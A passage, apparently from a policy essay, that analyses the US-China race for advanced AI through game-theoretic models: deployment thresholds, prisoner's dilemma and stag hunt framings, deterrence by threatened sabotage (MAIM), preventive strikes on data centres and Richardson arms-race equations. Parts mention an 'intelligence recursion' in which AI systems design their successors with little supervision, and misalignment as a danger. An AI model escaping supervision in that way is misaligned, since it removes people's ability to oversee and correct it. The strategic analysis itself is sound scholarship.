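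Confidence in one's own safety makes the result worse. If a country thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first also reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. With D at 1,000, its advantage from deploying rises from 70 to 170, and a larger D would raise it further. The people who worry most about a catastrophe may then be the most eager to get there first. (The same formula works in the other direction, though Tan doesn't pursue this. A country that thought its rival's AI was the safer one by the same margin would prefer to wait.)

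The prize also has to go almost entirely to the winner. With the numbers above, the loser would need about 44% of it before waiting became the better choice. Tan assumes that the first country to succeed will dominate the other in every field, but a loser with a survivable nuclear arsenal would keep its territory and independence. If much of V is the value of avoiding conquest, such an arsenal makes winning less urgent.

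### Whether waiting reduces the risk

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a country waits, its rival deploys anyway and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that both sides get 0 if neither deploys. Waiting now has an average payoff of −200q, while deploying still has a payoff of −130, so the country deploys only if q is above 0.65. This is Ellsberg's formula with W at 0, F at −130 and S at −200. Doubling the catastrophe raises the threshold to about 0.83, so a larger catastrophe now makes the country more reluctant to deploy. Tan's result is the special case in which q is 1, and it shows that fear of a catastrophe will not restrain a country that is certain its rival will go ahead.

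Waiting could also help if the rival used the time for safety research, which makes the AI safer in Tan's own model. If the rival slowed down once nobody was chasing it, and its chance of success rose from 80% to 90%, the loss from waiting would be only 100. Waiting would then be better than deploying, even if the rival were sure to deploy in the end.

Tan defends the model as describing a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. That fits the past few years, but it may not hold for a decision to deploy a particular system, especially if both governments have become frightened of it. That doubt also weakens the prediction that "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable AI disasters, will fail to slow the race. A disaster that persuaded both countries that D was larger would raise their thresholds unless each was already nearly certain that the other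 would go ahead. But if each concluded mainly that the other was careless, the disaster could make both speed up.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which one side's decision to stop can influence the other's. The two sides are firms, though they say the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm keeps advancing its technology until it chooses to stop, and it cannot restart. The chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and the danger ends only when both have stopped.

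If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a bounded level of technology. Suppose one more month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, so continuing is worthwhile. Once the monthly risk exceeds the gain, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. It can stop without being left behind because it knows the rival will see it stop and then face the same choice. Competition still carries the technology further than a monopolist might take it, because part of the gain comes from overtaking the rival.

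In this model, a firm that stops unilaterally reduces the shared risk because the other firm follows. The result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is irreversible. But a government that paused its programme could restart it within weeks, and its rival would know that.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the alternatives

Many people describe the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. If they are right, a promise to hold back is useless without enforcement, because each country would break it even if it trusted the other to hold back.

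In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the description fits. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country is certain to reach AGI first and gets A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c from the added danger.

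A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18.

If c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 60 each, when they could have had 70 each by holding back. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 58 instead of 70, so it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. Accelerating is no longer the dominant strategy, and the game becomes a coordination game. But both countries accelerating is still an equilibrium, because once one has accelerated, both lose c anyway, and the other gains 18 by joining in.

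The decision therefore depends on a threshold here too. When c is 30, a country should accelerate if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so.

Abraham and colleagues make two important assumptions. The first is that both countries agree about the risks and rewards. If one government thought that c was 10, it would accelerate whatever its rival did, and the rival would then accelerate too, even if it was convinced that c was 30. The second is that a second country's acceleration adds nothing to the danger. If it reduced each side's payoff by another 20, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival was already racing, because joining would otherwise gain it only 18. They acknowledge both limitations, and Tan's result depends on the same assumption about waiting as the second.

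In a repeated version, AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. With c again at 10, a country is better off by 8 if it is accelerating when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country will keep to the baseline pace only if it gains about 0.9 more per round that way than by accelerating. At a 50% chance, it would have to gain 8 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI looks more imminent, which is when restraint would matter most.

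The countries could agree that if either accelerated, both would race from then on. This threat would work only if mutual restraint were more profitable than mutual racing, AGI were fairly distant, and each country could tell when the other had accelerated. A slower pace may not earn more before AGI arrives, unless haste would lead to accidents or waste a lot of money.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game played once, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as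 misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier because players can punish each other later, but in Root's analysis it makes matters worse. This can happen when each round leaves a lasting advantage, since a country that has fallen far behind may be unable to punish anyone. In both RAND models, though, cooperation becomes more attractive only when the shared danger is large.

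Critics of the prisoner's dilemma description took this point further in 2026. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A country that builds it alone gets either the prize of winning or a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a bad bet when the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, each country prefers to hold back if the other does. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. The critics add that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, so fear of the rival cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

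The algebra is right, but fear of losing still affects whether anyone cooperates. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90, with a 15% chance of catastrophe and even odds of winning if both build. A country should then hold back only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −50, the game is still a stag hunt, but the country has to be 84% sure. A government that expected losing to mean subjugation might race even if it accepted the rest of the critics' argument.

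Some leaders of AI companies talk as though they were in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked if he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Chief executives risk little by making such remarks, and neither man speaks for a government. If they mean what they say, though, the obstacle is that each side lacks assurance that the others would pause, and providing that assurance is easier than changing what each side wants.

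### What a rival can see

Assurance requires information, and most of these models give the players far more of it than real governments have. Fudenberg and Koh show how much this matters by adding a delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would fall further behind while its rival, unaware, kept increasing the danger. If the delay is short enough and payoffs meet a technical condition, the race always ends, though somewhat later than it would with perfect information.

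They then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is intermediate it can backfire at first, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that information before it stops.

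Tan finds a different drawback to good information. A leader that can verify its rival is years away from deploying has time to work on safety, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Inspections could therefore calm the early part of a race and cause panic near the end. Sarah Kreps is more optimistic, arguing in "Racing Toward Clarity" (in Kreps and colleagues) that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. Faster development might shorten the period of uncertainty, but on Tan's account it is dangerous for a side to know that it is about to lose.

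Mazarr worries about a situation in which the United States or China believes the other is on the verge of superintelligence. The evidence would probably be ambiguous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is about to use a decisive AI system. It then learns that the rival's leading laboratory has stopped publishing and moved its staff to a guarded site. If this would happen 80% of the time when the rival was about to use such a system and 10% of the time otherwise, the government should raise its estimate to about 7%. A second sign of the same strength, such as a sudden diversion of chips from commercial customers, would raise it to 39%.

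That is well above a threshold of 0.20 and well below one of 0.95, so the same two reports could justify a strike in one case and not in the other. The calculation also assumes the signs are independent. A laboratory that had just discovered a spy might do both things for that reason alone, so the second report should then add very little, though an anxious government could easily give it full weight.

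An AI crisis would probably last longer than a missile attack, in which leaders may have only minutes to decide. Ellsberg's formula compares striking now with waiting for a fixed period, but a government that waits a week can usually still strike at the end of it. Suppose the rival has a 3% chance of striking each week. With vulnerable forces and F at −20, waiting another week is worthwhile only if the crisis has at least a 12% chance of ending in that time. With survivable forces and F at −95, a 0.2% chance is enough. Extra time therefore helps most when forces are already survivable. A long, unresolved crisis could still end in a strike if forces are vulnerable.

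All these calculations also assume that both governments would recognise a strike. They would recognise a nuclear strike, since missiles have either been launched or they haven't. In Tan's model, the race ends when one country deploys AGI, and Abraham and colleagues assume it arrives in exactly one country at a definite moment, but an actual programme may never pass through such a moment.

Two governments could then agree on every fact about a programme and still disagree about whether a strike had begun. If an American company used AI to speed up its own research, officials in Washington might think the United States was still waiting, while officials in Beijing thought it had already struck. Beijing's estimate of q would be close to 1, so even a threshold of 0.95 would offer no protection. Washington would struggle to correct the mistake, because it would have to show that it was refraining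 from something the two governments had never defined.

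## Judging deterrence by threatened sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) tries to define what rivals in an AI race must not do, and to deter them from doing it by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. A state that expects this has little reason to make the attempt.

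### What MAIM proposes

The argument starts from the fear that a rival that builds superintelligence may dominate every other state if it keeps control of it, and may endanger everybody if it doesn't. A government that takes both possibilities seriously has reason to stop the project even without knowing which would happen. Promises would not reassure it much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

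*Superintelligence Strategy* gives top priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that improves AI rather than just assisting with it. A country that managed a recursion might turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and its AI systems would be designing their own successors with very little supervision.

For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see such a project and disable it, and the project's owner must believe that they would disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the first two conditions hold today. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most of these developers have lax security, and powerful states could block their chip supplies for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals and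 prepare attacks on their computers.

A ladder of responses is supposed to make the threat of sabotage believable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, describes it in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The ladder runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker learn whether a mild measure is enough.

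Several other measures are meant to make the arrangement safer. States would agree on the ladder in advance, tie threats to specific security interests and hold talks to clarify their red lines, the acts that would provoke sabotage. They would avoid hardening AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Eventually they would accept verification, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. MAIM is part of a larger strategy that also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive, but Mazarr rightly calls it the linchpin.

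MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, which has confused the debate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear which its proponents meant, and assessed the forecast. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, said that AI projects are already vulnerable and that states should work to keep them vulnerable. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad, since governments may sabotage each other's projects whether or not doing so is wise.

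### MAIM and the three kinds of stability

MAIM does better on first-strike stability than one might expect, given that it needs both countries' AI programmes to be vulnerable. Striking first gains little when the victim can still sabotage the attacker's data centres. In this respect, data centres resemble the cities that each superpower left exposed as hostages.

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence weakens as a project nears success. Destroying a data centre that was about to produce a decisive weapon would make the attacker safer, which destroying a city would not have done. The threat may also stop working once a rival has superintelligence, because the rival may then be able to block any attack. This gives a government a reason to strike while it still can.

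This makes crisis stability the weak point. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that anyone could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous. They warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a warning Mazarr has since repeated. Suppose two governments each review the other's programme once a year, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a recursion under way. The chance of at least one false alarm in the ten reviews over five years is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An escalation ladder makes false alarms less dangerous because the first response would be small, but only if there is time to escalate in steps.

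MAIM is meant to stabilise the arms race by making a lead less valuable, since a rival can destroy it. But a country that wants to escape the threat can still compete by hiding its data centres and building better tools to sabotage everyone else's. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy like this for the United States, which would harden its projects, obscure their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on red lines.

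### Where the line would be

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. The target must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must understand where it is.

A recursion is a poor fit for deterrence by threatened sabotage because AI progress is gradual. A country can advance in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. If each step speeds up research by 5% and a rival would react only to a jump of 10%, research becomes twice as fast after 15 steps without triggering a response. In autumn 2026, METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, which shows how this could look in practice. This speedup was not a recursion, but there is no visible boundary between the two.

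Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of doing AI research, creates different problems. Better programming models tend to be better at AI research too, so the line would cover much ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can add to its abilities after the main training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific enough activity to deter, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Governments can clarify their positions in talks, and if the talks fail, one government can use a first act of sabotage to show the other that it has gone too far.

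Vague threats can deter, but the power grid is an easier case than AI. A government might not know how much damage to a grid would bring retaliation, but everybody would know if the lights went out. With AI, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened.

The speed of a recursion also matters. MIRI cites people who find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between a recursion and superintelligence. Suppose a government needs two months to detect a recursion, one to decide what to do, and one for each of three rungs of the ladder, for a total of six months. It has time to spare if the recursion takes a year, but if the recursion takes four months, it either gets through only the first rung or skips straight to the most dangerous one and loses the benefit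 of having a ladder.

MIRI would move the line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these far more easily. But this is a different policy from MAIM, because it would prevent advanced AI altogether, and states would give up some of its benefits.

### What a rival could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Large data centres are easy to find, but their buildings look much the same whether the computers inside are serving customers or designing a new AI. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training across many sites or conceal it. Even when a project is in plain sight, observers may not be able to tell how dangerous its models are.

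*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to detect a rival's violation but can get them only by threatening to punish a violation it cannot yet see. The state could instead threaten other targets, including ones unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. MIRI notes that this looks like blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

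Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to rely on espionage first and add inspections later, as fear pushes them to cooperate. This weakens the charge of circularity, because spies can get some information without anyone's permission. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, who also co-wrote the earlier critique, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American developers closely, because the developers' security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. But he also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have excellent information about an American project and still misjudge what it would lead to.

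Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They say poor information would push frightened governments towards rash attacks even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. This is a fair answer if governments are already tempted to attack, but if they are not, a doctrine that describes a rival's research as an imminent threat to national survival may help to tempt them.

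### Whether delay is enough

Sabotage seldom destroys an AI project for good. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware are limited by how much of it they reach. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the standard example of a successful attack, but MIRI says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but he has yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, stopped AI development.

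Some attacks could be cheap and damaging. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The report also predicts that China would delay shipments of replacement parts, most of which are made in Chinese factories. Such an outage would last about as long as most estimates of the American lead over China, or longer. But an attack on one site would set the whole American effort back by less than that, because the developer could move its most important work elsewhere.

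Even if delaying the target's project would be enough for the attacker, the threat of sabotage may not deter the target. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state which gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. The target may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 30. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, carrying on is worth 100(1 − s) − 30 on average, so the state gives up only if sabotage is more than 70% likely to work. If success is worth 1,000, the figure rises to 97%. A threat to the project alone therefore deters least when the prize is enormous, and MAIM is based on the assumption that superintelligence is such a prize.

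Threatening something besides the project could deter a state more. If sabotage also brought penalties worth 50, whether or not it stopped the project, the state in the first example would give up when sabotage was more than 20% likely to work. MIRI therefore thinks MAIM would have to rely on its upper rungs, where the danger of war is greatest. MIRI allows that cautious leaders might give up sooner than the averages imply, because few want to answer for losing a huge investment.

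Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat would make the project slower and more expensive, since it would need protection. It might also steer developers away from a recursion and towards methods that frighten rivals less. And a state that kept going despite repeated warnings would have shown its intentions, which would help others justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable. This aim is modest and reasonable, but it means that MAIM would mostly slow a determined state down. *Superintelligence Strategy* also makes the much stronger claim that no state would "dare" to bid for dominance.

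### Threatening a nuclear power

The credibility of a sabotage threat also depends on how the victim would respond. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr expects that a missile strike could not reach enough targets, and even if it could, it would be more dangerous than a cyberattack.

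Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid weakens their argument. They use America's vague nuclear threat to show that imprecise red lines deter cyberattacks. If that threat deters attacks on the grid, it should also deter many cyberattacks on American data centres, particularly as the centres become more important to the economy and the armed forces.

They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence is itself coercive and could count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. Their other reply is that norms change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and governments that come to see superintelligence as a mortal danger may learn to accept attacks on projects that are building it. Both replies may be right in the long run. At present, though, training a large model is a normal commercial activity, so a government that bombed a data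 centre to stop it would have to persuade the world that it was acting in self-defence.

Threats at the bottom of the escalation ladder are more believable, because states already carry out cyberattacks against each other without going to war. A defender of MAIM suggested in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing a model's weights also counts as maiming, since it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft has the advantage that it has never led to nuclear war.

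Covert sabotage is a bad way to send a message, however. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, since the risk of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who causes the loss. But they also want early attacks to show that a line has been crossed, and a failed training run that looks like a software bug doesn't show that. To get the message, the victim has to know that a rival caused the failure and why, and then it also knows whom to retaliate against.

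### Making the first strike the policy

Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM "inverts" the logic of mutual assured destruction. Cold War stability rested on secure second strikes, whereas MAIM would make a first strike the normal way of enforcing the rules. With his own Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr tries to restore the older logic by making such strikes not worth carrying out.

Hendrycks and Khoja had conceded the description five months earlier. They write that mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM is "preemption", like American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists would call most of this prevention. Complaints that MAIM lacks a secure second strike seem irrelevant to them. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, checked MAIM against seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and found four missing and three doubtful. But several of those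 features, such as the survival of retaliatory forces, matter only if the threat is to retaliate.

This is a good answer to the objection that MAIM is a bad copy of nuclear deterrence. It also means that the long nuclear peace isn't evidence for MAIM. A policy of preventive attack should be judged by what is known about preventive attacks, starting with when a government would think one worthwhile.

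### When an attack would look worthwhile

Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival won the race, and 40 through war and retaliation if it attacked the rival. The attack would have a 0.5 chance of stopping the rival. Let p be the chance that the rival wins if left alone.

- Waiting costs 100p on average.
- Attacking costs 40, plus 50p for the times when the attack fails and the rival may still win.

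The government should attack only if 50p is greater than 40, so p must be above 80%. If the attack has a 90% chance of working, p only needs to be above about 44%. In general, an attack is worthwhile when p is greater than the harm from war divided by the product of the loss and the attack's chance of success.

| Attack | Loss if the rival wins | Cost of attacking | Chance it works | Rival's chance of winning must exceed |
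|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Open strike, more reliable | 100 | 40 | 0.9 | 44% |
| Open strike, costlier war | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | Never pays |
| Reliable strike, smaller stakes | 50 | 40 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Covert sabotage | 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 25% |

The loss of 40 could represent a 4% chance of nuclear war, if such a war would mean a loss of 1,000. At 6% the expected loss is 60, and an even chance of stopping the rival is no longer worth the risk, even if the rival is otherwise certain to win. Covert sabotage usually fails in this example, but its expected loss is so small that a government only moderately worried about its rival would try it. On these numbers, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are better options, and open strikes look like a last resort.

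Timing also counts against an open strike. Late in the race, a government can be most certain that its rival will win, but by then the rival may have better defences or spare copies of a finished model.

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM's forecast comes true at about 25%, which he gets by multiplying three personal judgements. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Because the second step already includes the delay, his figures imply a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down. Lowering each of the three estimates by ten percentage points would reduce the final figure to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%.

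Countries that can't compete in AI may be more tempted to attack. China can hope to copy an American model within months, but Russia may have no such prospect. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

The most thorough study of preventive war over AI, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), is less alarming. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds that a country is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This reverses the usual assumption that the country that is behind would attack.

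A country that already had AGI might be tempted to attack a rival, because it could use AGI to make the attack more reliable and to limit the retaliation. With a 90% chance of success and a loss to the attacker of 20, an attack would be worthwhile if the rival had more than a 22% chance of catching up. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its early nuclear monopoly, so the temptation may be easier to resist than this calculation implies.

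Beliefs matter as much here as in a crisis. The RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists the variables that create pressure for a preventive attack. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. Advocates of MAIM hold roughly these beliefs, which helps explain why they expect attacks and Burdette and Demelash mostly do not.

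### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, since states have often feared what a rival would do with a weapon it had not yet built. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. They found this more likely when the two countries had fought each other before or had divergent foreign policy interests, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

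All three applied to the United States and China in the early 1960s. The two had fought in Korea a decade earlier. American officials studied ways to attack China's nuclear facilities and raised the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack unprovoked, and China tested one the following month. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials sounded out other governments about a strike on China's nuclear sites, but they did not carry one out.

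Most of the attacks that did happen were on countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, as it had in Iraq in 1981, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Exceptions are rare, and the clearest came in wars that had already begun. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither attack led to nuclear retaliation. They suggest that a nuclear arsenal does not protect everything a country owns, but they are weak evidence that a country at peace would attack a nuclear power.

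The results also varied with the target. Syria's programme depended on one building, which it did not rebuild. Iraq responded to the 1981 raid with a larger and more secret effort. Iran had spread its programme over several sites, some of them deep underground, and its enemies attacked it repeatedly, first with Stuxnet and later with bombs. A big AI programme looks more like Iran's than Syria's, with the important difference that its owner would be a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja candidly compare MAIM with the "ongoing" campaign against Iran, which implies that a single attack would rarely end a programme.

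### What officials and analysts contemplate

RAND has run exercises to see how people with policy experience might react. Predd and colleagues describe one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which participants acted as advisers to the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

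Across six runs, participants spent much of their time considering whether these claims were true. They often wanted to speed up American AI with capital investment and looser energy rules. Some options might help American AI but undermine strategic and crisis stability, and how seriously participants considered them depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage in AGI would be and what it would lead to. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

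The exercises are weak evidence of how often real governments would attack. Girven, also of RAND, describes them as two-hour sessions intended for preparedness rather than prediction, and a game that short can't reproduce the fear of an actual war. Sabotage was common in the games MIRI describes, but those scenarios were about superintelligence from the start.

In late August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report that brought military strikes into the public debate. Its author, Jacob Stokes, had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Press accounts presented the report as a call for military action. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) put strikes on Chinese data centres in its headline.

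CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* covers much more than strikes. It offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges, and CNAS (2026) introduces it in its newsletter as a study of geopolitical competition. On strikes, the French trade article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* quotes Stokes as calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. According to the article, he still wants the government to plan for extreme measures, including strikes and cyberattacks, in case China gets close to AGI. He is advising the government to prepare an option, so the word "consider" in the headlines is accurate as far as it goes, but readers who took it as a recommendation to bomb China were mistaken.

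Planning can still affect stability. Military staffs prepare for many wars that nobody intends to fight, and a president with no plan might make a worse decision in a hurry. But Chinese officials may also have read the headlines. If they concluded that an attack was more likely, they would have more reason to hide their data centres, and in a crisis they would be closer to deciding that striking first was better than waiting. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that presents MAIM to a general audience, proposes that the United States make clear which rival projects it would not accept. Press coverage of a think-tank report is a poor way to do that, because it conveys the threat without the conditions for carrying it out.

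### Data centres in wartime

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that a government at war may regard commercial computing as a legitimate target, even outside its enemy's territory. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm a rival.

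Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf were not an example of MAIM. Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and the sites were American property within its reach, which is enough to explain the attacks. The sites were in two countries that have no nuclear weapons, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence.

A war over Taiwan could remove the same inhibitions between the United States and China. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. In the calculation above, much of the expected harm to the attacker comes from the risk of starting a war, which matters less to a government already at war. If that reduced the expected harm from 40 to 15, an attack with an even chance of success would be worthwhile when the rival's chance of winning the race was above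 30%, compared with 80% in peacetime. The risk of nuclear escalation would remain and might be higher.

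## Judging arms-race stability when the inputs are compute and algorithms

What the United States and China build before a crisis largely determines how tempting an attack would look during one. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, was among the first to work out mathematically when rivals would stop building up their forces in response to each other. He began trying to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War.

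### Richardson's equations

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the standard form of the model for two countries with arms x and y:

- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is the speed at which a country adds arms. The country builds faster the more arms its rival has (ky) and more slowly the more arms it already has to pay for (ax). The constant g stands for grievances, which push a country to arm regardless of how many arms its rival has. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, allowed g to be negative for a country that is happy with the existing treaties.

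If the restraint terms a and b and the reaction terms k and l are all positive, the race settles when ab is greater than kl. Suppose both countries start with 20 units of arms, a and b are 0.4, and g and h are 10. If k and l are 0.2, ab is 0.16 and kl is 0.04. Calculating in yearly steps, we find that each side has 26 units after one year, 40 after five and 47 after ten, and both level off at 50. If k and l are 0.5, kl rises to 0.25. Each side then has 32 units after one year, 93 after five and 211 after ten, and in the model both keep growing without limit.

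Because the condition depends on the products, a calm country can stabilize a race with a nervous one. If k stays at 0.5 but l falls to 0.2, the race settles again, but only once the nervous country has 150 units and the calm one has 100, so a stable race can still be very large.

Goodwill also affects whether countries race. When k and l are both 0.5 and the grievance terms are −10, the two countries disarm if each starts with fewer than 100 units and race if each starts with more. An agreement that got both below 100 could therefore sustain itself.

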